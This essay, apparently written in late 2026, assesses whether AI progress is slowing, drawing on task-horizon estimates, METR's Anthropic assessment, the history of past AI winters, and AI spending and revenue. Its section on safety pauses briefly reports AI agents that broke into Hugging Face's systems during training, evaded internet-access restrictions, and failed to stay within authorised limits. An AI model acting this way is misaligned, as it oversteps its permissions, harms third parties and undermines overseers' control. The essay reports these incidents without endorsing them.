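Companies have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at their own staff's tasks. Naam uses these figures to argue that the benchmark trends are misleading. He estimates that models can complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, after adjusting in the models' favour for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths inferred from Epoch AI's index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the difference comes from how people time the tasks. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times faster.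 Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave the index's estimates three to four times as long as Naam's.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmarks. OpenAI's own *Research acceleration* (2026) seems to conflict with this. It estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

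Both can be true. Suppose success falls with task length along the same kind of curve that METR uses, and fit it to OpenAI's two categories, treating each as a single task length in the middle of its range:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
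| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubles in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changes. Agents got better at long tasks faster than they became reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are very rough, because they come from extending a curve based on two points to much shorter tasks, and rounding in the percentages alone can shift them by several minutes. But the October figure is close to Naam's estimate.

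Which horizon matters depends on the use. A researcher who can check a result quickly and try again benefits from a 50% success rate, while a company that wants to leave the work unattended needs far more than 80%. In OpenAI's results, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. As researchers come to trust agents, they may also give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

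### Has progress doubled in speed at Anthropic?

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, it gave METR information about its training, compute and the results of unreleased models, and let METR interview staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR attributes most of the increase to the use of AI in research.

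Outsiders can check little of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index favours tasks that are easy to verify. METR also acknowledges that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster than it was.

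The newsletter writer Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Naam points out that Anthropic was also catching up with its competitors, and a company can speed up by catching up without making the frontier advance any faster.

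Sources disagree more sharply about the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the acceleration. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, because spending covers staff and data as well as compute. If Imas and Garicano are right, the acceleration would be expensive to sustain.

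Neither account shows a slowdown. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment.

### Steady gains at a rising price

An index can rise steadily despite diminishing returns if budgets grow fast enough. If the index rises in a straight line, by 15 points a year, while the cost of a training run keeps growing 2.8-fold a year from $500 million, the first 15 points add $900 million to the cost of a run, the next 15 add $2.5 billion, and the 15 after that add $7.1 billion.

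The index would rise more slowly only once growth in compute slowed. In the calculation based on Nesov's figures, slower compute growth cut progress to 65% of its former pace, or 42% if algorithms also improved more slowly. At those rates, the index would gain about 9 or 6 points a year. Index readings from 2026 can't test this prediction, because compute was still growing quickly.

This is also the best way to read the most prominent recent claim that scaling is in trouble. It comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years and published its 2026 report on 10 November. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the report's main findings that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints". *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026)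 adds that the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

The panel describes pressure on the inputs to one method, but it did not find that capabilities had stalled. It found that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented, and it expects the next five to be equally surprising if that pace continues. The panel also has reason to be careful about forecasting limits, because Stanford HAI, which administers the study, says the 2021 panel's insiders underestimated how far scaling would go.

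The 2026 panel also concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its economic effects don't appear in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Weak returns could coincide with rapid technical progress, since businesses may take years to reorganise around a technology. They could also mean that benchmark gains don't carry over to useful work, as Naam's figures suggest. Zitron (2026) also focuses on finances, arguing in *AI Is Slowing Down* that the industry will need at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive.

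A more direct measure of value is the price of a task that a model actually completes. The research firm SemiAnalysis published a test called GDPx in November 2026, with long tasks in 11 fields including chip design, finance and law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) gives the success rates and the average cost of an attempt, and dividing one by the other gives the cost per success:

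| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 | about $430 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | about $150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | about $560 |

A buyer would also have to pay someone to find the successes among the failures. All the models scored zero in law, but OpenAI reports strong results for GPT-6.2 Astra on different legal assignments, so the scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. SemiAnalysis also believes that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

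GDPx has only one set of results, so it can't show whether the price is rising or falling. OpenAI's comparison of its own models suggests that it is falling rapidly. According to IBTimes UK, the company claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The two releases were eleven weeks apart. On the same test, Fable 5.2 cost about 20 times as much per task as GPT-6.2 Astra and scored lower. Costs that vary this much between competitors are weak evidence about a limit on the technology.

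### Slowdowns by choice

Companies also slowed their work in 2026 for safety reasons. OpenAI paused some RL training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models in September, after another agent evaded restrictions on internet access during training. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

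Such decisions can flatten a chart of released models even when the underlying methods still work. They are poor evidence for the first two links of the hypothesis, since OpenAI shelved a model that was hard to control, and nothing indicates that it had failed to improve. The effect on releases was also brief, as OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, at most about seven weeks after the shelved model would have come out. A pause lasting years would be a stall by the definition used here, but ending it would require a decision or better safeguards rather than a new paradigm.

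### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

Forecasters who expected rapid progress became more confident in November 2026. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI Futures Project (the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario) and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano moved their predictions earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi gives somewhat less than a 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027, and describes his view as more cautious than the AI Futures Project's.

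The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is far more conservative. Surveyed in April and May 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of forecasters with strong track records. The survey's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

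Steady progress could take until 2050 to reach so high a standard, so that date doesn't imply a stall. Ord's forecast is more relevant. In a 2026 discussion of his essays on the cost of reinforcement learning and long reasoning, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Epoch AI's index offers a rough test of these views. If the recent trend continued from GPT-6 Astra's 167 points, the best model would score about 181 or 182 in September 2027. If the whole frontier moved at twice that pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the best model would score about 196. At 42% of the recent pace, it would score about 173. These scores are far enough apart to distinguish even with an error of a few points, provided companies release their best models and Epoch AI has benchmarks hard enough to separate those models.

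## What happened in the earlier AI winters?

An AI winter requires a slowdown, which benchmarks can reveal, but it also requires funders to give up on AI. Popular accounts list two winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. The historian Thomas Haigh accepts only the second, arguing in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the field grew steadily through the 1970s. But in both periods, sponsors paid for systems that worked in demonstrations and then disappointed in ordinary use. The earliest case was machine translation.

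### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that turned selected Russian sentences into readable English. American defence and intelligence agencies wanted to follow Soviet science, and they and the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded research on machine translation for about a decade. They then asked for an independent assessment, which came from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

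*Language and Machines*, a 1966 report by a National Academy of Sciences committee, puts government spending at $19.8 million. The Department of Defense paid $11.9 million, the NSF $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million.

The committee found that no program could translate general scientific text without human help. Ambiguous words were a large part of the problem. The Russian words for "cell" and "tissue" also mean "cage" and "fabric", so one program turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". Another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". A human translator picks the right meaning by knowing what the passage is about, but nobody knew how to give a program that knowledge.

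In a test with physics texts, readers of unedited machine translations were 21% slower than readers of human translations and had 29% lower comprehension. Editing the output made it more readable but removed the savings. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed human editors, and its edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary ones. Human translators were also plentiful, with about 500 looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

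Pierce proposed spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, more than the roughly $2 million a year that the agencies had been spending on translation. But he wanted the money to go to basic research, and the committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years.

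Hutchins also thinks people exaggerate the report's impact. Projects at Harvard and two other universities had ended before it appeared, and one at the University of Texas lasted until 1975. He estimates that the agencies had really spent only $12–13 million on American translation research, since much of the Air Force's money probably went to computer equipment. The committee's own figures show Air Force spending falling from $2.0 million in 1964 to $680,000 in 1965. The report therefore probably sped up a decline that had already begun.

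### What a perceptron can't learn

Another early hope was the perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt built in the late 1950s with military funding. As Haigh describes in a later Communications of the ACM article, *Between the Booms*, a camera with 400 pixels fed signals through 512 weights to eight outputs, and training adjusted the weights until the outputs matched the examples. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only one layer of weights can recognise only a very limited range of patterns.

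The simplest pattern out of its reach is "one or the other, but not both". Take a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. To recognise the pattern, it needs all of the following:

- Neither input is on, and the unit stays off: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first input is on, and the unit switches on: w₁ > t
- Only the second input is on, and the unit switches on: w₂ > t
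- Both inputs are on, and the unit stays off: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least zero, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works, and more training can't change that.

An extra layer solves the problem. One unit can switch on when at least one input is on, another when both are, and the output when the first unit is on and the second is off. But researchers had no established way to train such a network, because an error at the output could come from the weights in any layer.

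Neural networks then largely disappeared from mainstream AI. They had lost out to programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, an approach that was still well funded at the time. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The symbolic approach soon had critics too. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, had predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to perform every human function in an organisation in much less than 25 years. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which was receiving more and more AI grant applications, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view. Lighthill spent two months on his survey, which the council published with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

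Lighthill blamed many of the disappointments on the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a problem by searching has to consider sequences of choices, and their number multiplies with every step. Suppose there are 10 choices at each step and the computer checks a million sequences a second:

| Steps in the solution | Sequences | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10^6 | 1 second |
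| 10 | 10^10 | 2.8 hours |
| 15 | 10^15 | 32 years |
| 20 | 10^20 | 3.2 million years |

If each step of a search multiplies the possibilities by ten, a computer 1,000 times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Programs that worked on a puzzle or a tabletop of coloured blocks therefore failed on larger problems, and faster hardware could not fix this.

Lighthill found that the programs that did succeed contained a great deal of human knowledge about one subject, which ruled out most of the possible sequences. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory data. Because people had to supply new knowledge for each subject, this approach offered limited hope of general intelligence. Pretraining narrows RLVR's search in a similar way, but across many subjects at once.

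Lighthill supported automation for specific purposes and computer models of the brain. He saw little value in the work that was supposed to connect them, chiefly building general-purpose robots. He also found that conventional engineering was often ahead of AI. For example, one conventional system could already land aircraft, and regulators had required a failure rate below one in 10 million.

An overview published with the archived report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI in Britain that lasted almost a decade, until a meeting in September 1982 led to a new national programme. The overview describes the survey as an attempt to get an unbiased view. Haigh says the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* says, more neutrally, that the survey was meant to help the council decide on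 grant applications.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

In the United States, a change in the rules for military research probably mattered more than the Lighthill report. According to a history from the National Academies Press, most federal support for AI came from the Defense Department, especially its research agency ARPA (later DARPA). In the 1960s ARPA gave large sums to a few well-connected groups at universities such as MIT and Stanford, without making them compete for the money or commit to specific results.

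Congress then restricted ARPA to work with direct military relevance. Haigh dates the restriction to 1973 and links it to concern about the military's influence over universities during the Vietnam War. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* dates a similar law, the Mansfield Amendment, to November 1969. If the pressure began that early, Lighthill can't have caused it. DARPA attached more conditions to its money, and Haigh thinks any cuts affected the famous laboratories most. Researchers at those laboratories also wrote most of the memoirs, which may be why later accounts treat their troubles as those of the whole field.

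Haigh's main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Its membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. It therefore grew by about 23% a year during the supposed winter, up from about 19% a year before it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in Google's collection of English-language books also rose steadily through the 1970s. They had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which people usually describe as a golden age.

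These figures measure interest rather than funding, since a student could join SIGART cheaply even as laboratories lost their grants. Haigh's evidence therefore refutes a general collapse of interest, but it doesn't rule out serious cuts at a few leading laboratories, which he accepts as possible. A winter requires a lasting fall in both funding and interest. Britain came close to one and American machine translation had one, but American AI as a whole probably did not.

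### Expert systems and their upkeep

The next boom built on what Lighthill had praised in DENDRAL. DENDRAL's creator, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, promoted expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. For example, if an order includes more disk drives than the cabinet can hold, a rule might add another cabinet. An engineer interviewed the specialist, wrote the rules, ran them on test cases and corrected any errors. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional.

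Haigh describes the expert-systems boom in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. The prime example was XCON, which turned customers' orders into detailed specifications for computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Companies rushed to set up AI groups, and one entrepreneur recalled that a new expert-system firm seemed to form every week.

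But somebody had to maintain the rules as products changed. A new rule can conflict with any existing one, and 480 rules form about 115,000 pairs. Doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs, though the rules in most pairs never interact. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

DEC could afford this. If each specialist cost $150,000 a year, the bill would have been about $9 million, less than a quarter of the claimed savings. But a smaller company that saved $1 million a year and needed ten specialists would have lost $500,000 a year. Many customers found that a product sold as a replacement for scarce experts required them to hire AI specialists, who were also scarce and whose wages had risen because of the shortage.

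Much of this software ran on expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* argues that expert systems failed because they required specialised hardware and couldn't compete with cheaper desktop computers. That is a good explanation for the collapse of the hardware market, but customers could have moved their expert systems to desktops. The cost of upkeep better explains why so few wanted to keep them.

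Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas, experts disagreed about whether they were practical, and start-ups with university connections sold them. But databases became standard business software, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the world's most successful companies. Hype and inexperienced start-ups alone therefore can't explain the expert-system crash.

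### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Governments had added to the boom. In 1982 Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason and use ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that the United States would lose its lead in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless it spent heavily on expert systems. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes.

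The American response included DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing*, a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, reports that DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993. DARPA promised Washington three applications: an assistant for fighter pilots, a battle management system and a self-driving vehicle. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought it foolish to promise particular applications from uncertain research. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to do so and secured the funding.

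The plan assumed that existing methods were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better computers. Speech recognition progressed well, but other projects had disappointing results, and the government was also cutting its budget. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987 and later redirected its computer research towards high-performance numerical computing.

Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, had described such a collapse at the main American AI conference in 1984. In his worst case, the military vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, the start-ups would close and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the label "AI". He said some people called this the "AI Winter". Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the collapse was happening just as McDermott had described.

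Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 to a low in about 1999, and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Some of this decline came from people giving the work other names. Companies kept using coded rules but called them "business logic", and many researchers preferred "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". Universities continued to teach AI, and in South Korea funding and publications rose. But grants became harder to get in the United States and Britain, which left fewer opportunities for graduate students and young researchers.

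### What continued through the lean years

The methods that eventually replaced expert systems were already under development when the market crashed.

| Method | Early work | When it prevailed | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical language processing | IBM's speech research in the 1970s | About 1992 | 15–20 years |
| Bayesian networks | Judea Pearl's work in the mid-1980s | Mid-1990s | 10 years |
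| Backpropagation | Article in *Nature*, 1986 | 2012 | 26 years |
| Convolutional networks | Research in the 1980s | 2012 | More than 20 years |

IBM wanted a new market for its mainframe computers. Its researchers estimated from a large body of text how likely each word was to follow another, instead of trying to encode the rules of English. They used these probabilities to choose between words that sounded similar. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust charges.

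By 1984 the system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. If that meant ten hours for five seconds of speech, the system had to run about 7,000 times faster to keep up with a speaker. By the end of the 1990s, similar software ran on ordinary personal computers. In the late 1980s, about twenty years after the ALPAC report, IBM also applied statistical methods to translation, with striking results.

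Bayesian networks represent beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. They let AI researchers handle uncertainty that strict logical rules could not, and they gained acceptance sooner than neural networks.

Backpropagation solved the problem of training multi-layer networks, which had been open since *Perceptrons*. The program measures the error at the output, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each weight would have reduced the error. It adjusts every weight accordingly and repeats the process with more examples. Developers still train language models this way.

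Convolutional networks, which Yann LeCun pioneered, apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can therefore detect it anywhere, and has far fewer weights to learn. Bell Labs used neural networks to read handwritten digits, and a commercial cheque-reading machine incorporated the technology in 1996. Recognising handwritten characters had seemed completely out of reach to Lighthill.

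Even so, neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s. The turning point came in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, a deep convolutional network, in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. AlexNet ran on graphics processors, a cheap source of computing power, and easily beat specialised programs that other teams had refined for years.

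### Did the winter bring forth the next method?

The dates are strong evidence that researchers didn't need a winter to invent the next method. Backpropagation appeared in *Nature* in the year that AI conference attendance peaked. IBM's statistical work was even older, and both Pearl's networks and Bell Labs' research began before the crash. In the earlier change of method, too, DENDRAL was already running when Lighthill wrote his survey.

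A winter might still have helped these methods spread. Haigh argues that loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas, and AI did become more varied in the 1990s. Researchers tried insect-like robots, evolving programs, simulated life forms, probability and neural networks. In the 1970s and early 1980s, symbolic AI had so dominated the textbooks and leading departments that most students never encountered neural networks.

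But the new openness didn't bring neural networks much support. IEEE Spectrum notes that by the 1990s they were as unfashionable as symbolic AI, because both seemed to have failed. Much of the important work depended on organisations with their own reasons to fund it, such as IBM and Bell Labs, or on academics outside the main AI departments. The cuts may well have slowed work elsewhere by reducing the number of young researchers.

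Computing power and data probably limited progress more than funding did. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it grew about 8,000-fold between 1986 and 2012. At that rate, a laboratory with ten times its rivals' budget could have run any given experiment six to seven years before them. On this rough estimate, generous funding might have brought a result like AlexNet forward to the mid-2000s, if somebody had also collected enough labelled images, but it could not have produced one in 1990.

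Some approaches fell short despite funding. Gwern's *ARPA and SCI* suggests that Strategic Computing had mixed results because many of its goals were premature. Cyc, a project to encode everyday knowledge by hand, began in the 1980s boom and has continued since. By 2017 it had 24.5 million rules but was still far from general intelligence.

The cuts therefore seem to have had little effect on which methods researchers invented and a mixed effect on how quickly those methods spread. Symbolic AI's rivals benefited from the loss of confidence in it, but they could have done so without general funding cuts. This is a judgement from a handful of cases, because nobody can test how the 1990s would have gone with larger grants.

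### The conditions for a winter

Progress had not stopped before either round of cuts. Speech recognition was improving when DARPA lost patience with Strategic Computing, and AI research was still growing when the British government's funders lost confidence. The two episodes had other conditions in common, and each suggests something to check today:

| Condition | 1960s and 1970s | 1980s | What to check now |
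|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors had paid for a specific result that didn't arrive | Automatic translation, general-purpose robots | A self-driving military vehicle, software as good as an expert | Which results have companies promised by which dates, and how many have they missed? |
| Success in favourable cases didn't carry over | Selected sentences, tabletops of blocks | XCON worked for DEC, but few companies could copy it | Does success on customers' ordinary work rise along with benchmark scores? |
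| Something cheaper did the job | Human translators, conventional engineering | Desktop computers, ordinary software | Does a usable result cost less with AI, including the cost of checking and correcting it? |
| A few sponsors could withdraw much of the money | US defence agencies, the Science Research Council | DARPA, large companies with AI groups | How much spending would remain if the largest funders halved their budgets? |
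| Sponsors were under pressure for other reasons | Limits on military research | Government budget cuts | Do today's funders face high debts, falling profits or political pressure to cut? |

The cost of a usable result is probably the most informative of these. Relational databases also began with disputed promises and inexperienced start-ups, but they survived because customers could use them profitably without a large team of specialists. Expert systems met that standard at DEC but not at most other companies.

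## Would a technical stall now bring a funding collapse?

A technical stall would probably cut AI investment sharply, because companies are building data centres for demand that they expect to keep growing fast. It wouldn't necessarily cause a winter, since customers already pay more than $100 billion a year for existing models. Investment can also fall without a stall. In autumn 2026, investors began to lose confidence in AI companies while benchmark scores were still rising.

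### Spending and revenue

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are on course to spend roughly $700 billion on capital investment in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027, mostly on data centres and chips, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026). Tom's Hardware put their 2026 plans at $725 billion after the first-quarter results, and counts that include later increases reach about $760 billion.

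AI companies' revenue is much smaller. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) take Anthropic's figures from the documents it filed to sell shares. OpenAI is still privately held, and the figures for its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) come from unnamed sources who spoke to the Financial Times in October and the Wall Street Journal in December.

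| | Amount | Period in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, quarterly revenue | $11.5 billion | April–June | Company filing |
| Anthropic, quarterly revenue | $16.96 billion | July–September | Company filing |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue | close to $50 billion | Early October | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue | $50 billion | End of November | Unnamed sources |

Newspapers had widely reported in August that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $68 billion. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that the two figures differ because of accounting. The higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's, and the lower one was net.

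The October figure looks plausible. OpenAI reportedly told investors that its annualised revenue had grown 77% during the third quarter, which implies it began the quarter at about $28 billion. If annualised revenue averaged $39 billion over the quarter, actual revenue was just under $10 billion. Ploog (2026), in *Open AI missar målen*, attributes almost the same revenue figure to Reuters, along with an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in.

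Growth then seems to have stopped. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* cites a Wall Street Journal report that November's figure was about 20% below OpenAI's internal target for the quarter. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, which doesn't cover October or November.

Anthropic is still growing, but more slowly. In October it told investors that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, slightly below the figure it later filed. Bloomberg Opinion (2026) puts quarterly growth at around 50%, down from 140% earlier in the year. Revenue also rose by less in dollars, about $5.5 billion in the third quarter compared with $6.7 billion in the second, so the larger base doesn't fully explain the slowdown. But growth had to slow eventually, whatever happened to the models, because at 50% a quarter Anthropic's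 revenue would reach almost $9 trillion a year within three years.

### How slower progress would reach budgets

Share prices would react first, because they depend on expected growth. Suppose investors want a 10% annual return and expect a company's profits to grow 7% a year indefinitely. A standard formula values the company at 1/(0.10 − 0.07), or about 33 times next year's profit. If they come to expect 5% growth, the multiple drops to 20 and the share price falls by 40%, even though next year's profit is the same. The company would then raise much less money by selling the same number of shares.

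Chip orders also depend on how fast demand for computing grows. Suppose a cloud company with 100 units of computing capacity buys 70 units in a year, 20 to replace worn-out ones and 50 to meet new demand. If it expects half as much new demand, it buys 45, or 36% fewer. If it expects none, it buys 20, or 71% fewer, although its customers use as much computing as before. Chip sales could therefore collapse if AI use merely stopped growing.

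Debt makes such a slowdown more dangerous. The Business Times reports that the large cloud companies issued $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. The last figure is more than half of what the big four spend in six months at their 2026 pace, though the money may not all have gone into AI. The companies owe fixed interest and lease payments that they took on expecting faster growth. Weekly trading in insurance against default by seven AI-linked companies rose from $2 billion in July to more than $9 billion in September. More investors want protection against default or want to bet on it, but that doesn't mean default has become likely.

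AI companies also finance one another. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips, and Oracle has a contract worth around $300 billion to supply OpenAI with computing power. If OpenAI's sales fell short, its suppliers would lose revenue, and Nvidia would lose on its investment.

A stall would also expose the leading companies to more competition. These companies can charge a high price for a new model while it is better than the alternatives. If the best models stopped improving, competitors would catch up and the price would fall. At the lower end of Epoch AI's estimate, the price of a given ability falls about fivefold a year, so a company that offered nothing new would need five times as much use each year to keep its revenue constant. Lower prices may well lead customers to use more AI, but use might not grow as fast as prices fall.

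Many customers already accept a model that is good enough. Enterprise Technology Research surveyed 200 companies in September 2026 and found that cheaper open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accounted for more than a third of the tokens businesses used, up from 23% a year earlier. Bloomberg Opinion reports that respondents expected that share to reach 41% within a year. Because these models cost less, their share of spending must be smaller than their share of tokens. Microsoft and Meta have also cut their internal use of Anthropic's Claude in favour of their own systems.

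A stall would save the leading companies some money. OpenAI, for example, could use some of its research chips to serve customers if larger training runs no longer produced better models. But every competitor could do the same, and the extra capacity would push prices down further.

### What the investment has to earn

The revenue needed to recover an investment depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts:

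yearly revenue needed = investment / (useful life in years × margin)

Margin here means the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff, but before paying for the equipment. For the $700 billion that the big four are spending in 2026, the results are:

| Useful life | 50% margin | 30% margin | 50% margin, plus a 10% annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $700 billion | $1,167 billion | $807 billion |
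| 3 years | $467 billion | $778 billion | $563 billion |
| 5 years | $280 billion | $467 billion | $369 billion |
| 6 years | $233 billion | $389 billion | $321 billion |

Doubling the chips' life from three years to six halves the revenue needed each year to recover the cost. The Business Times expects a chip to stay profitable for only two to five years, because newer chips soon outperform it. The calculation treats all the spending as if it went on chips, which overstates the revenue needed, because buildings and power connections last much longer.

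At recent rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $118 billion a year. That is half the revenue needed in the most favourable row at a 50% margin, and a quarter of the revenue needed if chips last three years. The comparison is rough, because the cloud companies also sell AI and use it to improve products such as search and advertising. Microsoft and Amazon report combined AI revenue of $60–70 billion a year, but some of this probably comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so adding it to the $118 billion would count that part twice.

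These sums cover a single year's spending. If companies spent $700 billion every year, they would eventually need $1.4 trillion a year in revenue at a 50% margin, whether chips lasted three years or six. Six-year chips would give them twice as much computing to sell as three-year chips, but they would save money only by buying fewer chips. The Business Times cites $2.5 trillion as the annual revenue needed for current and planned spending, which is what spending $1 trillion a year would require at a 40% margin.

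Growth from $118 billion to $1.4 trillion is about twelvefold. At 50% a quarter, that takes a year and a half, so investors who extrapolated from Anthropic's third quarter could think the spending reasonable. At 10% a quarter, which would still be excellent for most companies, it takes six and a half years, and most of the chips bought in 2026 would be obsolete by then.

### The autumn of 2026

AI shares fell in several steps:

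| Date | News | Market reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | OpenAI's annualised revenue is near $50 billion, not $68 billion | Nasdaq index down 1.25% |
| Week to 16 October | Gartner warns of write-downs | Nasdaq down 4%, the AI cloud provider CoreWeave down over 25% |
| November | Doubts about profits and financing costs | Nasdaq down 3.8% |
| 4 December | OpenAI is behind its revenue target | Nasdaq down 2.4% in afternoon trading |

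Gartner, a research firm, warned that as much as $3.5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure could be at risk of steep write-downs by 2030. It also predicted that 80% of independent AI cloud providers could face mergers or takeovers, according to Asianet Newsable. John Lovelock, Gartner's chief forecaster, told CNBC that computing capacity already exceeded demand and that companies were giving much of it away.

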